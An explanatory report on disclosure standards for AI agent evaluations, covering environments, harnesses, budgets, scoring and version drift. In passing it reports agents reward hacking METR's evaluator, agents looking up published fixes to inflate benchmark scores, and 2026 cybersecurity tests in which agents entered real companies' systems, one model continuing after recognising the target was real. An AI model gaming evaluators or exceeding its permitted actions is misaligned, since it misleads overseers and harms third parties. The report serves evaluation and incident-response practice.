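# What research programmes on autonomous AI agents should disclose

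## What an agent result consists of, and what it means to reproduce it

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools to act on its surroundings. It might read files, run a command and use the output to choose the next command. Companies, government institutes and academic groups test agents on sets of tasks and publish the share that the agents complete. Buyers compare models by these scores, and developers also use them to judge risk. The scores depend not only on the model but also on the software around it, the machines it works on, the spending limit and the scoring method, and published accounts often leave some of these out.

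In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) describe comparing a paper and a blog post whose scores differed by about ten points for nominally the same model on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks. After an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's code, they still could not tell which score to cite. One report used the benchmark's official software to drive the model, and the other used custom software. The official version had also changed its label in the meantime, so "the official version" no longer identified a single program. Moghadasi and Ghaderi thought both reports had taken a reasonable approach. Their frustration led them to audit twelve benchmark papers, and they found that the papers on agents disclosed less than those on older, static tests.

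They do not name the two reports, but published scores for GPT-5 mini, a small model that OpenAI released in August 2025, differ by about the same amount. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) reports 71.0%. The leaderboard run by the benchmark's own developers lists 59.9%. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own tests, includes the leaderboard figure on its benchmark page, *SWE-bench Verified*.

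OpenAI left out 23 tasks that would not run on its machines, and listed them. If GPT-5 mini had failed all 23, its score on the full set would have been 67.7%, so the omission explains at most 3.3 points of the eleven-point gap. OpenAI also ran the model at high reasoning effort (a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts), while SWE-bench (2025), the team behind the benchmark, used medium. It is less clear what software OpenAI used. The SWE-bench team says OpenAI used Agentless, a system that generates many one-shot edits and picks the best. But OpenAI named no such system in its announcement, and it counted the tool calls that GPT-5 made on the benchmark, which fits poorly with one-shot edits. There is therefore some reason to doubt the SWE-bench team's second-hand account.

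### One repair task, from prompt to score

A single task shows where each of these facts comes into a result. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) includes one from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. A user had reported that the function `kernS` crashed on the expression `(2*x)/(x-1)` because the code used a variable before setting it. The agent gets the user's report and the SymPy code, and must edit the code to fix the crash.

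The *environment* is the task and everything the agent can act on: files, machines, services and network. Here it is a container, a sealed package of operating system and files that testers can copy between machines. In its version, Epoch AI cuts off network access and deletes the project's later history, because that history contains the human repair and an agent could look it up. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) counts the environment's starting state as part of an agent's input, alongside the wording of the task.

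A language model by itself only produces text. The *harness* is the software that turns the text into action: prompts, tools, memory, retries and stopping rules. (Many sources say "scaffold".) The SWE-bench team's harness, mini-SWE-agent, is short enough to follow in full:

1. It sends the model the bug report with a set of instructions, among them to leave the tests alone and to answer with some reasoning and exactly one command.
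2. It extracts the command from the reply and runs it in the container, with a limit of 60 seconds. If the reply holds no command, or two, the model gets an error message instead.
3. It adds the output to the conversation, keeping only the first and last 5,000 characters when the output is long, and sends everything back to the model.
4. It repeats this until the model issues a submission command or reaches a limit.

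The instructions recommend an order of work. For `kernS`, the agent would find the function, write a script that triggers the crash, edit the code and run the script again. A *run* is one attempt at one task, from start to stop. The *budget* is the set of limits on a run, which in this harness are 250 steps and $3 per task. Epoch AI instead limits tokens, the units of text that providers use to count and bill model use. Each token is about a short word. Epoch AI allows two million tokens of new input and output, plus twenty million tokens of repeated input that the provider has cached.

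When the run ends, the *evaluator* decides whether the agent did the task. An evaluator can be test code, a judging model or a person, and the automated kinds are also called "graders". SWE-bench uses two groups of tests that the agent never sees. Tests in the first group fail on the broken code and should pass after the repair; for this task, one checks that `kernS` returns the right fraction. Tests in the second group pass before the repair and must still pass afterwards, which guards against damage elsewhere. The agent gets credit only if both groups pass, regardless of what it claims to have done. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight, where the evaluator should check whether the reservation exists in the database.

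Anthropic also separates the agent harness, through which the model acts, from an "evaluation harness", which launches tasks, records steps and adds up grades. "Harness" alone means the agent harness. Since the model cannot act without one, any test of an agent tests the model and harness together.

### From single runs to a public claim

The `kernS` run yields one pass or one failure. A published score needs a *reporting rule*, the procedure that turns a set of runs into a number, including how crashes and exclusions are treated. The choice of rule can matter more than the choice of model. Suppose an agent succeeds on three out of four independent runs at every task. Its score can accurately be reported as 75% with one run per task, 98% with three runs per task if one success is enough, or 42% with three runs if all must succeed. Moghadasi and Ghaderi note that without cost figures a reader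 cannot tell whether an accuracy score comes from one pass or from a search over a thousand attempts.

A *research programme* is an organised series of agent runs on which one body bases public claims. Its claims need more disclosure than a single run does, because people make choices between runs that even a complete log of the final runs does not record. They try prompts and drop the weak ones, fix bugs, replace machines, leave out tasks that will not start, and decide when to stop.

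The best guidance on this point is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members are nine countries and the European Union. It asks evaluators to record the settings they tried, the ones they discarded and the reasons for their final choice. It also asks them to tune on one set of tasks and report on another, and ranks failure to do so among the most common and consequential mistakes in *elicitation*, which means drawing out a system's best performance. The Network formally leaves agent tests outside the document's scope but adds that the practices apply to many of them.

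Programmes also change their evaluation setups. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded its harness, environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified, and scores rose significantly. Epoch gave the new setup a new version number, re-evaluated key models and removed the older results from its default chart. Without the version number, a reader would have mistaken the higher scores for progress in the models.

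### Three ways to check a result

People use "reproduce" for three different checks, and each calls for different material.

**Re-execution** means running the same setup again. It requires the exact model version, harness, prompts, settings, environment, budget, task list and evaluator. The SWE-bench team supplied nearly all of this for GPT-5 mini. They published the full prompt, the agent's code and the commands to type, and noted that the 500 tasks took about an hour and a half and cost $18. But such instructions go out of date. The team warns that results from releases 1.x and 2.x of mini-SWE-agent are not necessarily comparable, because the model calls tools through a formal interface in 2.x, while 1.x extracted commands from the model's text. Providers can also point a model's public name at a different model without notice, which is why Moghadasi and Ghaderi want the date of every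 run.

Even a perfect re-execution will not produce the same score, because outputs vary between runs. The International Network notes that this happens even with the model's randomness setting at zero, for reasons such as how the provider batches requests. For 500 independent tasks and a score near 60%, chance gives a standard deviation of at most 2.2 points. Two faithful executions can easily differ by a few points but would very rarely differ by eleven, so chance is a poor explanation for the GPT-5 mini gap.

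**Re-scoring** means scoring the stored runs again. It needs little money and no access to the model, but it does need the *run record*, the stored log of what the agent saw and did, what the environment returned and how the run ended. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a case from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. METR estimates a "time horizon", the length of task, measured in human working time, at which an agent succeeds with a given reliability. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes were *reward hacking*, where an agent gains credit from the evaluator without doing the task as intended. Disqualifying those successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. Both estimates were based on the same agent behaviour, and a reader with only the final scores could not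 have made the correction. Re-scoring cannot show what the agent would have done with another harness or a larger budget.

**Replication** means testing the same claim with a new setup. It needs the fewest files and the clearest statement of the claim. For example, the leaderboard's score of 59.9% neither confirms nor refutes the claim that "GPT-5 mini solves 71% of SWE-bench Verified", because the claim doesn't specify the harness or the effort level. The claim that "GPT-5 mini comes close to GPT-5 on these tasks" holds up better under a new setup. OpenAI's figures put the two models 3.9 points apart, and the SWE-bench team, using its own harness and lower effort, found a difference of about five points, even though GPT-5 mini's score was eleven points lower.

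### Disclosure is not correctness

These checks don't show whether an experiment was a good one. In another task from the original SWE-bench, a user of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, had reported that a function ignored its `copy` option. The hidden test required the repaired code to issue a deprecation warning in one exact wording, which the project's developers had settled in a discussion that the agent could not see. The report, the code and the test are all public, so anyone could re-execute the task faithfully, but a sensible repair without that wording would fail every time.

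OpenAI and the benchmark's developers created SWE-bench Verified to remove such tasks. Software developers reviewed 1,699 of the original tasks, and a deliberately strict filter removed 68.3% of them. OpenAI later explained in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* that scores on the cleaned set had come to reflect how much a model had been exposed to the benchmark in training, and Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Fuller descriptions of individual runs would not have fixed either problem. Disclosure did help reveal the first, since OpenAI could compare the public test with the public bug report and see that they did not match.

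A poor disclosure score doesn't show that the work was careless, either. Moghadasi and Ghaderi stress that the researchers may have worked carefully but never written down the details. Without those details, readers can't tell whether the work was careful.

### What the claim is decides what to disclose

In its 2026 playbook OpenAI sorts the claims that evaluators make into three kinds.

A claim of *capability under strong elicitation* is that a system can do a type of task when the setup draws out its best credible performance. The main doubt is whether the testers tried hard enough. If the harness lacked a feature the model needed, or the budget ran out while scores were still climbing, the result is only a lower bound on the system's capability. The reader therefore needs to know what the testers tried, how large a budget they gave the agent, and why a capable user might work that way.

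In a *controlled comparison*, the claim is that one system beats another under shared conditions. A plain harness does little harm here as long as both systems use it. The reader needs proof that the tasks, scoring and budget were the same, and that the testers used either one harness or a fixed set they chose in advance. OpenAI's launch figures for GPT-5 show how easily a comparison can fall short of this. OpenAI reported 74.9% for GPT-5 against 69.1% for its older model o3, and noted that GPT-5 had a short extra prompt urging thorough verification, which did not benefit o3. The note suggests that the figures compare two separately tuned systems.

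A reader assessing a claim of *safeguard robustness* (that a model's protections hold against misuse) needs to know which protections were active, what kind of adversary the testers assumed and how much effort they allowed the adversary.

OpenAI has an interest in where these lines are drawn, because it builds models that others test and asks outside evaluators to run at least a baseline with Codex, its own coding harness. But the International Network takes a similar position, holding that scoring should always be the same across models, while how strictly testers standardise prompts and settings should depend on what they want to learn. OpenAI acknowledges that its scheme does not cover claims about propensity, meaning how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and says that the effect of harnesses on those claims needs more work.

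By this reckoning, the two GPT-5 mini scores may both be sound. The leaderboard's 59.9% serves a controlled comparison, for which the SWE-bench team deliberately avoids tuning its harness. OpenAI's 71.0% reads more like a capability claim, and for that purpose the missing name of the harness is a serious omission. The list of 23 skipped tasks matters much less, because those tasks could change the score by three points at most. There is no settled practice for ranking facts by importance. NIST, the American standards agency, writes in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices are "only beginning to emerge". Moghadasi and Ghaderi define full disclosure as enough information for a competent reader to attempt a faithful re-execution. Judging a claim can take less than that, but it takes more where discarded settings matter. The question for each part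 of an agent result is therefore which facts a competent reader needs to judge the claim.

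## The environment: tasks, machines and network access

In the `kernS` repair, the environment was one container with SymPy's code inside. In a test of web research, the environment can include most of the internet. Readers need to know what an environment contained because its contents affect both the score and safety. In 2026, several laboratories found that agents being tested had reached real companies' systems.

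### Where the environment ends and the harness begins

A search tool is partly in the environment, which the agent acts on, and partly in the harness, the software around the model. The harness includes the tool's description in the prompt, the code that sends the query and the rule that shortens long results, while the environment includes the search engine's index and the pages it covers. In unclear cases, whatever would stay in place if the same task were given to a different harness is part of the environment, as is anything the testers could not replace, such as the live web.

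Moghadasi and Ghaderi list the container image under "harness specification", with the tools and the stopping rule, rather than as part of the environment. The difference matters little on a disclosure form, as long as the image appears somewhere.

Memory limits are harder to interpret because the harness often runs on the same machine as the task and uses some of its memory. Salman, Halgamuge and Susnjak (2026), in *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems*, measured two agent systems, OpenClaw and NanoBot, on the same 23 prompts. Each fully completed 26% of them, but OpenClaw's peak memory use was on average about 19 times NanoBot's. A tight memory limit could therefore stop OpenClaw but not NanoBot, and a reader unaware of the limit would attribute the difference to ability. Researchers who report a memory limit should also state whether the harness had to fit within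 it.

### The task set and the tasks left out

Maintainers fix and replace a benchmark's tasks over time, so its name alone does not identify a specific set of tasks. A report should give the release or commit (the identifier of one saved state of the code), the number of tasks run and, if only some were run, which ones and why. Moghadasi and Ghaderi gave the original SWE-bench paper only half marks on this point. The paper gives the number of problems, 2,294, and a web address, but no release label for the data or the scoring code.

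Moghadasi and Ghaderi use the term *silent subsetting* for reporting a benchmark result after running only some of the tasks, without saying so or without saying how those tasks were chosen. The usual motive is cost, since a full run of a benchmark the size of WebArena (812 web tasks) or OSWorld (369 desktop computer tasks) can cost thousands of dollars per model. They consider it rational to run fewer tasks and object only to hiding it.

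OpenAI disclosed that its GPT-5 launch figures cover 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and listed the other 23. Such a disclosure lets readers calculate limits on the full score. If an agent solves a share *p* of *n* tasks from a set of *N*, its score on the full set must lie between *pn*/*N* (if it fails every missing task) and (*pn* + *N* − *n*)/*N* (if it solves them all). For GPT-5 mini, the lower limit is the 67.7% worked out earlier, and the upper limit is 72.3%.

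The range grows quickly as more tasks go missing. If only 100 of 500 tasks are run, it is 80 points wide, and the reader has to rely on how the testers picked the 100. A random draw would give a standard error of at most five points, but that calculation doesn't apply if the testers picked by hand. Tasks that fail to start on a given machine are not a random draw either, as they may come disproportionately from large or old projects. If the report lists the omitted tasks instead of only counting them, anyone with task-by-task results for another model can drop the same 23 and compare both models on the same tasks.

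### Images, tags and resets

To start from the same files, a reader needs the same container *image*, the stored package from which testers start each container. One way to request an image from a registry, an online store for images, is by *tag*, a label such as `osworld-env:latest`. The image's owner can point the tag at another image at any time, so someone who downloads by tag next year may get a different image from the one the testers used.

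A *digest* is a fingerprint that software computes from the image's content, usually with SHA-256, a function that turns data of any length into a 256-bit number. An image consists of layers of files. The software computes a fingerprint for each layer and lists these fingerprints in a short document. The fingerprint of that document is the digest of the whole image, so changing one byte in any file changes the digest. Anyone who downloads an image by digest can repeat the computation and reject an image that doesn't match. The owner cannot move a digest to new content, because there is no known way to find two different contents with the same SHA-256 fingerprint.

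None of the eight agent benchmark papers that Moghadasi and Ghaderi audited gave a digest. Several gave tags, and many gave neither. One person scored the papers in a single pass, and worked from the abstract and code repository for OSWorld and MLE-bench because the full text would not load. A second reader might find digests that the first missed, though probably not many. MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning engineering tasks, does publish the recipe for building its image. A recipe is better than a tag but weaker than a digest, because two people who follow it get images with different digests. For example, an instruction to install a library may fetch one version in March and another in June.

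A digest covers only the files, not the memory, processors or network. It also can't be used to retrieve the image once the registry has deleted it, so a programme that wants others to re-execute its runs should also keep a copy of the image.

Testers should also state whether each run began from a fresh copy of the image. If it did not, an agent may find scripts, notes or a finished solution from an earlier attempt, and the runs are no longer independent, which undermines any error bar based on them. Accounts, databases and messages on outside services survive a container restart, so testers should state which of these they restored and how.

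### Memory, processors and time

When Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents, its scores did not match the public leaderboard, and as many as 6% of tasks were failing because of machine errors. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task, but container software has separate settings for the amount it reserves for a container and the limit above which it kills the container. Anthropic had set both to the recommended amount, so a brief spike in memory use could end a run. The service used for the public leaderboard allowed such spikes.

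Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes the experiment that followed, in which engineers ran the same Claude model, harness and tasks under six resource settings, from the strict one to no limit. Raising resources from the strict setting to three times the recommended amount cut machine errors from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the change in score was within noise (p = 0.40). Most of the runs that crashed would have failed anyway.

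Above three times, machine errors fell by another 1.6 points while the success rate rose by almost four, so the extra memory did more than prevent crashes. From the strictest setting to the loosest, the success rate rose by six points (p < 0.01). In one task, which requires fitting a statistical model called a Bayesian network, some models begin by installing a large set of standard data-science packages. This works with a generous limit, but with a tight one the container runs out of memory before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and need little memory, so the limit determines which approach succeeds.

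The effect depends on the tasks. On 227 SWE-bench problems with ten runs each, five times the memory added only 1.54 points, and Anthropic reports no significance test for that figure. Chance can change a single-run score by more than that. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that a score based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run was picked. Repeated runs average out this variation, but they don't remove the effect of a small machine, which lowers the score every time. On this evidence, memory could not account for much of the eleven-point gap between the two GPT-5 mini scores.

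Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify the reserved memory and the memory ceiling for each task, and that readers distrust leaderboard gaps below three points until they know that the setups matched. It found the same direction of effect across its own models but has not rigorously tested others. Processor type, the number of containers running at once and network speed could also affect scores, especially with a time limit, because an agent on a slow machine gets less done in the same time. Anthropic's engineers also saw scores shift with the time of day, probably because the model's servers were busier, though they did not measure this formally. Readers can check most of these factors if a report gives the hardware, both memory figures, the time limits and the dates.

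### Network access and published answers

An agent with a network connection can sometimes look up an answer instead of working it out. Many coding benchmarks draw on public projects whose fixes are online. Cursor, a company that sells a coding tool and trains its own models, used an agent to read run records from SWE-bench Pro, the harder benchmark that OpenAI recommended after giving up on SWE-bench Verified. In 63% of the tasks that Claude Opus 4.8 solved at its "Max" setting, Opus had retrieved the published fix. Cursor then sealed off the projects' version history and restricted internet access. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

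The 63% overstates how inflated the score was. It corresponds to about 55 of the 87 points, but closing off the answers lowered the score by only 14. If both figures cover the same tasks, Opus 4.8 could solve roughly three quarters of the tasks it had looked up without doing so. Cursor competes with other coding tools, but its own model lost more points than Opus 4.8, so the competition is not a reason for suspicion. Cursor changed the version history and the internet access together, so the figures don't show which of the two mattered.

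Looking things up is no fault in itself. A programmer would do it, and a claim about everyday use may call for an open connection, while a claim about repairing unknown bugs calls for a closed one. Either way a report should state whether the agent could reach the internet, which sites the testers allowed or blocked, and whether they removed later versions of the code from the environment. (Faulty tests can distort a coding score even when no answer leaks.)

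The live web raises a further problem, *drift*. A saved container image stays the same for years, but web pages change, search engines reorder their results and sites close. Two runs of the same agent a month apart may have different environments even though every setting matches. Drift can lower a score, when a page with a needed fact disappears, or raise it, when someone posts the answers. Benchmark users do the latter whenever they publish solved tasks, which is one argument for secret test sets. The effect is hard to measure because nobody can rerun a task on last year's web. Testers can store the pages and serve them from a fixed copy, which a digest can identify. If the claim requires the live web, they should at least publish the date of each run and keep a log of every page the agent fetched.

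The description should also cover *credentials*, the passwords and keys that open accounts and services. An agent with an administrator's password faces an easier task than one without. A report can list the kinds of account and what each one permitted without printing the credentials themselves. It should also state whether any credentials worked on a live system, and whether the agent could send messages, spend money or change data belonging to people outside the test.

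### What testers believed in 2026, and what was true

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, each reported that an agent had acted on real outside systems during a cybersecurity test. All three had switched off misuse safeguards to measure what the models could do.

OpenAI's case became public first. According to Mondaq's *Your AI Vendor’s Test Just Broke Containment* (2026), OpenAI was testing two models against 898 real software vulnerabilities in an environment it believed was sealed, but the agents got out and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's later *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) covers the attack of 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were the likely source.

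That news led Anthropic to review its own records of 141,006 runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six runs in which a Claude model had entered the systems of three organisations. The tests took place in environments belonging to an outside partner, Irregular. In the most serious case, the agents obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's production data. The third report, from the UK institute, concerned Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) briefly describes it.

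| Test | What the testers believed | What was true | Time to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, with Irregular | The environment had no internet access, and the prompt said so | Internet access was open | Earliest runs in April; organisations notified from 27 July; public on 30 July |
| OpenAI, internal | The environment was sealed | It had a flaw unknown to OpenAI | Attack on 11–13 July; OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July |
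| UK AI Security Institute | The agent had internet access, by design | The same, but the agent took unauthorised actions | Public on 4 August; Anthropic's account gives no date for the runs |

The difference in delay comes largely from who noticed the intrusions. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, and OpenAI disclosed it publicly within ten days of the attack. Anthropic's case involved three organisations, and the two it managed to reach had not noticed anything. Anthropic found all three incidents within two days of starting to look, but by then about three months or more had passed since the earliest runs.

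Fortune (2026) reported that Claude models "broke out" of an isolated environment. Anthropic disputes this, saying that its models used a connection someone had left open. It considers the incidents closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the model's values. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this interpretation, and METR is to review the transcripts independently. In this report's terms, the open connection was a fault in the environment, and the false statement in the prompt was a fault in the harness. Readers need to know about both to interpret what the agent did, because an agent that attacks a real company believing it is part of an exercise has shown something different from one that knows the company is real. Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that its target was real, whereas an unreleased research model stopped. Anthropic warns against reading a trend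 into three uncontrolled cases.

A line in a report such as "network access: none" should therefore record a check rather than an intention, and the report should say who tested the connection from inside the environment and on what date. Anthropic now asks its partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation, to permit no outside connection except to the model itself, and to keep the model's access keys outside the environment. It also asks them to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as statements of fact, which may turn out to be false. The British case shows that an accurate statement about the network is still not enough. The institute knew that the connection was open, so a reader would need to know which actions the testers had permitted and how they would have stopped a run that went further.

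OpenAI had a similar misconfiguration in a separate test with Irregular. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports Irregular's explanation that its customers' disclosures all stem from one underlying issue in one evaluation scenario. This fits poorly with Anthropic's account of three incidents in three different scenarios. A record of each configuration would settle the matter, and the article argues for such a "receipt" for every evaluation. If a fault is discovered months later, the customer can then check whether its own runs used the affected setup, which Anthropic had to find out by searching transcripts.

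### The October 2026 practices

On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary guidance for such cases, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. It uses the term "super intelligence" (SI), which MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* identifies as the Trump administration's term for AI. The guidance defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set, explicitly or implicitly. A "near-miss" is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident.

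Anthropic's cases seem to meet the definition, though this is debatable. The agencies expressly list exploiting a misconfiguration introduced by human error as a possible control incident, and the testers plainly meant the agents to stay inside the test environment. But the prompt told the agents to break into a target and set no limits on where to look, so a laboratory that preferred not to report could defensibly argue that the attacks were instructed.

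The agencies ask operators to preserve model weights, evaluation environments, network logs and rejected actions, as far as an investigation needs them. National Law Review, which summarises all ten practices, adds that operators should check whether strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. Preservation matters more because the same agent may act differently the second time. Participants in a NIST workshop in May 2026 named this as an obstacle to investigations, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Preservation can conflict somewhat with another of the practices, which recommends single-use machines where possible. A machine that is deleted after each run leaves investigators nothing to examine unless the testers have kept its image and logs. Investigators could also use the digest and configuration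 record that readers need for re-execution.

Operators should also notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including third parties that were not the final target, and share timelines and transcripts with their security staff. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* says operators are asked to share details with the public "where appropriate, as early as feasible". Lawyers writing in National Law Review read this request more narrowly, as sharing when and where required. They also advise companies to consider having a lawyer direct incident investigations, so that legal privilege protects the findings. Companies that follow this advice may publish less.

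Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the guidance leaves victims "dangerously exposed". Parnes co-founded a security company and so has a commercial interest in the point. The charge is too strong if it means that the agencies forgot outsiders, since they ask operators to notify outsiders and give them a way to report incidents. But the guidance is voluntary, is addressed to the organisations that run the agents, and sets no deadline firmer than "as early as feasible". An affected company that has noticed nothing depends on the laboratory to read the laboratory's own run records. Before July, Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of its transcripts after an evaluation.

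## The harness and the model settings

Chance, skipped tasks and machine memory each explain only a small part of the eleven-point gap between the two GPT-5 mini scores. That leaves the harness and the reasoning effort as possible explanations. Experiments on other models show that changing either one can move a score by eleven points or more.

### The parts of a harness

A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so before every step the harness has to assemble the model's input from instructions, tool descriptions and some version of what has happened so far.

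The *system prompt* contains the model's standing instructions. Epoch AI's prompt for SWE-bench Verified, like mini-SWE-agent's, includes an instruction not to change the tests, because a sound repair that also renames a method would fail the project's original tests. A benchmark's instructions can also conflict with the harness's. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, describe a web-research benchmark with instructions to return a blank answer if the agent found nothing, while the harness's instructions were to return an answer and mark a separate field "false". Some models returned an explanation for abstaining, which lowered their scores. Some prompts include worked examples. In the official code for TAU-bench, a simulated airline help desk, one harness used examples taken from the test itself. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this only after paying for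 the runs, and discarded the results.

The *tool list* determines what the model can do and how easily. SWE-agent, a harness for software repair, has a file viewer that shows 100 lines at a time and an editor that checks code for errors. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) say that such tools work better than plain shell commands. But when they gave SWE-agent's tools to a range of models, some models often called them incorrectly, and those runs failed. Epoch AI now supplies two editing tools, one in Anthropic's style and one in OpenAI's.

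The *control loop* is the rule for what happens after each reply. The simplest kind, known as ReAct, is the cycle of action and result that mini-SWE-agent follows. Agentless follows a fixed sequence instead. DeepSeek reported 57.6% on SWE-bench Verified for its R1-0528 model with Agentless, while Brand and Denain measured 33% with a tool-using loop. The loop doesn't account for all of that difference, since Agentless also chooses among many candidate repairs.

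*Memory* becomes a problem when a run outgrows the context window, which is the most text the model can take in at once. The harness can then drop the oldest messages or use *compaction*, which replaces earlier steps with a summary. The harness also either keeps or discards the private reasoning the model produced before each action.

A *retry* can mean resending a request that a server rejected, showing the model an error so that it can correct itself, or restarting the whole task. Readers need to know about restarts because they give the agent another attempt at the task. They also need to know whether the model sees its errors, because errors are so common. On two of the benchmarks that Kapoor and colleagues examined, almost every run included a failed tool call, even when the agent solved the task. A harness that ended the run at the first failed call would turn many of those successes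 into failures.

*Sub-agents* are additional model calls with their own instructions. In METR's Triframe harness, for instance, one advises on strategy before every action. Adding sub-agents does not always improve performance. Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* expands a harness in stages without changing the model, and retests agents on tasks from earlier stages. Agents sometimes failed tasks they had previously solved. The largest loss, 34.7% on the benchmark's measure of retention, came from adding specialist agents.

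The *stopping rule* decides when a run ends and what happens to unfinished work. When a model exceeds Epoch AI's token limit, the harness submits the code as it stands, and an unfinished repair may still pass. If the harness counted every such run as a failure, the same behaviour would get a lower score.

### Changing the harness and keeping the model

Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that switching harnesses on SWE-bench Verified changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model, by up to 15. The underlying chart compares three harnesses, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. The 11-point change for GPT-5 is about as large as the GPT-5 mini gap, so a difference in harness could produce such a gap even if the effort setting were the same.

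The largest published effect comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the agent must work out by playing. Scores depend on how few actions the agent needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results, published on the same day, for OpenAI's model in two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every provider and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations.

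| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

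The headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best results in each harness and come from different effort levels. At the same effort level, the gap between the harnesses ranges from 36 points at "max" to 80 at "low". Changing the effort level changes the score by 45 points in the Standard harness but by only about three in the other, where the model already scores near 100%. A reader who knows the effort level but not the harness could therefore badly misjudge how much effort matters.

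An earlier experiment suggests why the difference is so large. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examines why GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, had scored so poorly. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a list of past moves and brief notes. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI's engineers kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping messages. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. The engineers did not report a separate score for each change, so it is unclear which mattered more.

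TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. The new model was still far better than the old one, but the comparison overstated its lead by 37 points.

Changing the harness doesn't always make a difference. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared METR's default harnesses, ReAct and Triframe, with Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding products. Neither Claude Code with Opus 4.5 nor Codex with GPT-5 did better than METR's harnesses. A general harness can evidently be good enough for some models and tasks, but testers have to check each case.

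### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Before 2025, little data existed to separate the model's effect from the harness's. Kapoor and colleagues built the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), hosted at Princeton University, to provide it. They chose nine benchmarks covering coding, web navigation, science and customer service. Earlier work had tested four or more of HAL's nine models in the same harness on only two of these benchmarks.

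HAL's software starts any agent that offers a simple programming interface, spreads the runs over hundreds of virtual machines, and logs every model call and its cost. The team carried out 21,730 runs for about $40,000 and released the code and the run records, which contain 2.5 billion tokens. They skipped Claude Opus 4.1 on one web benchmark because they expected that test alone to cost about $20,000.

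For three benchmarks, HAL compared a specialised harness with a "generalist" one that used the same prompts and tools on every benchmark. The specialised harness did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard and in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified, but the generalist harness was usually cheaper. On Online Mind2Web, a test of website navigation, Claude models did better with the BrowserUse harness and OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct, so a leaderboard using only one harness would have favoured one company's models. Kapoor and colleagues also cite a ninefold cost difference on this benchmark between SeeAct with GPT-5 and BrowserUse with Claude Sonnet 4, but the difference can't be attributed to the harness alone because the models also differ.

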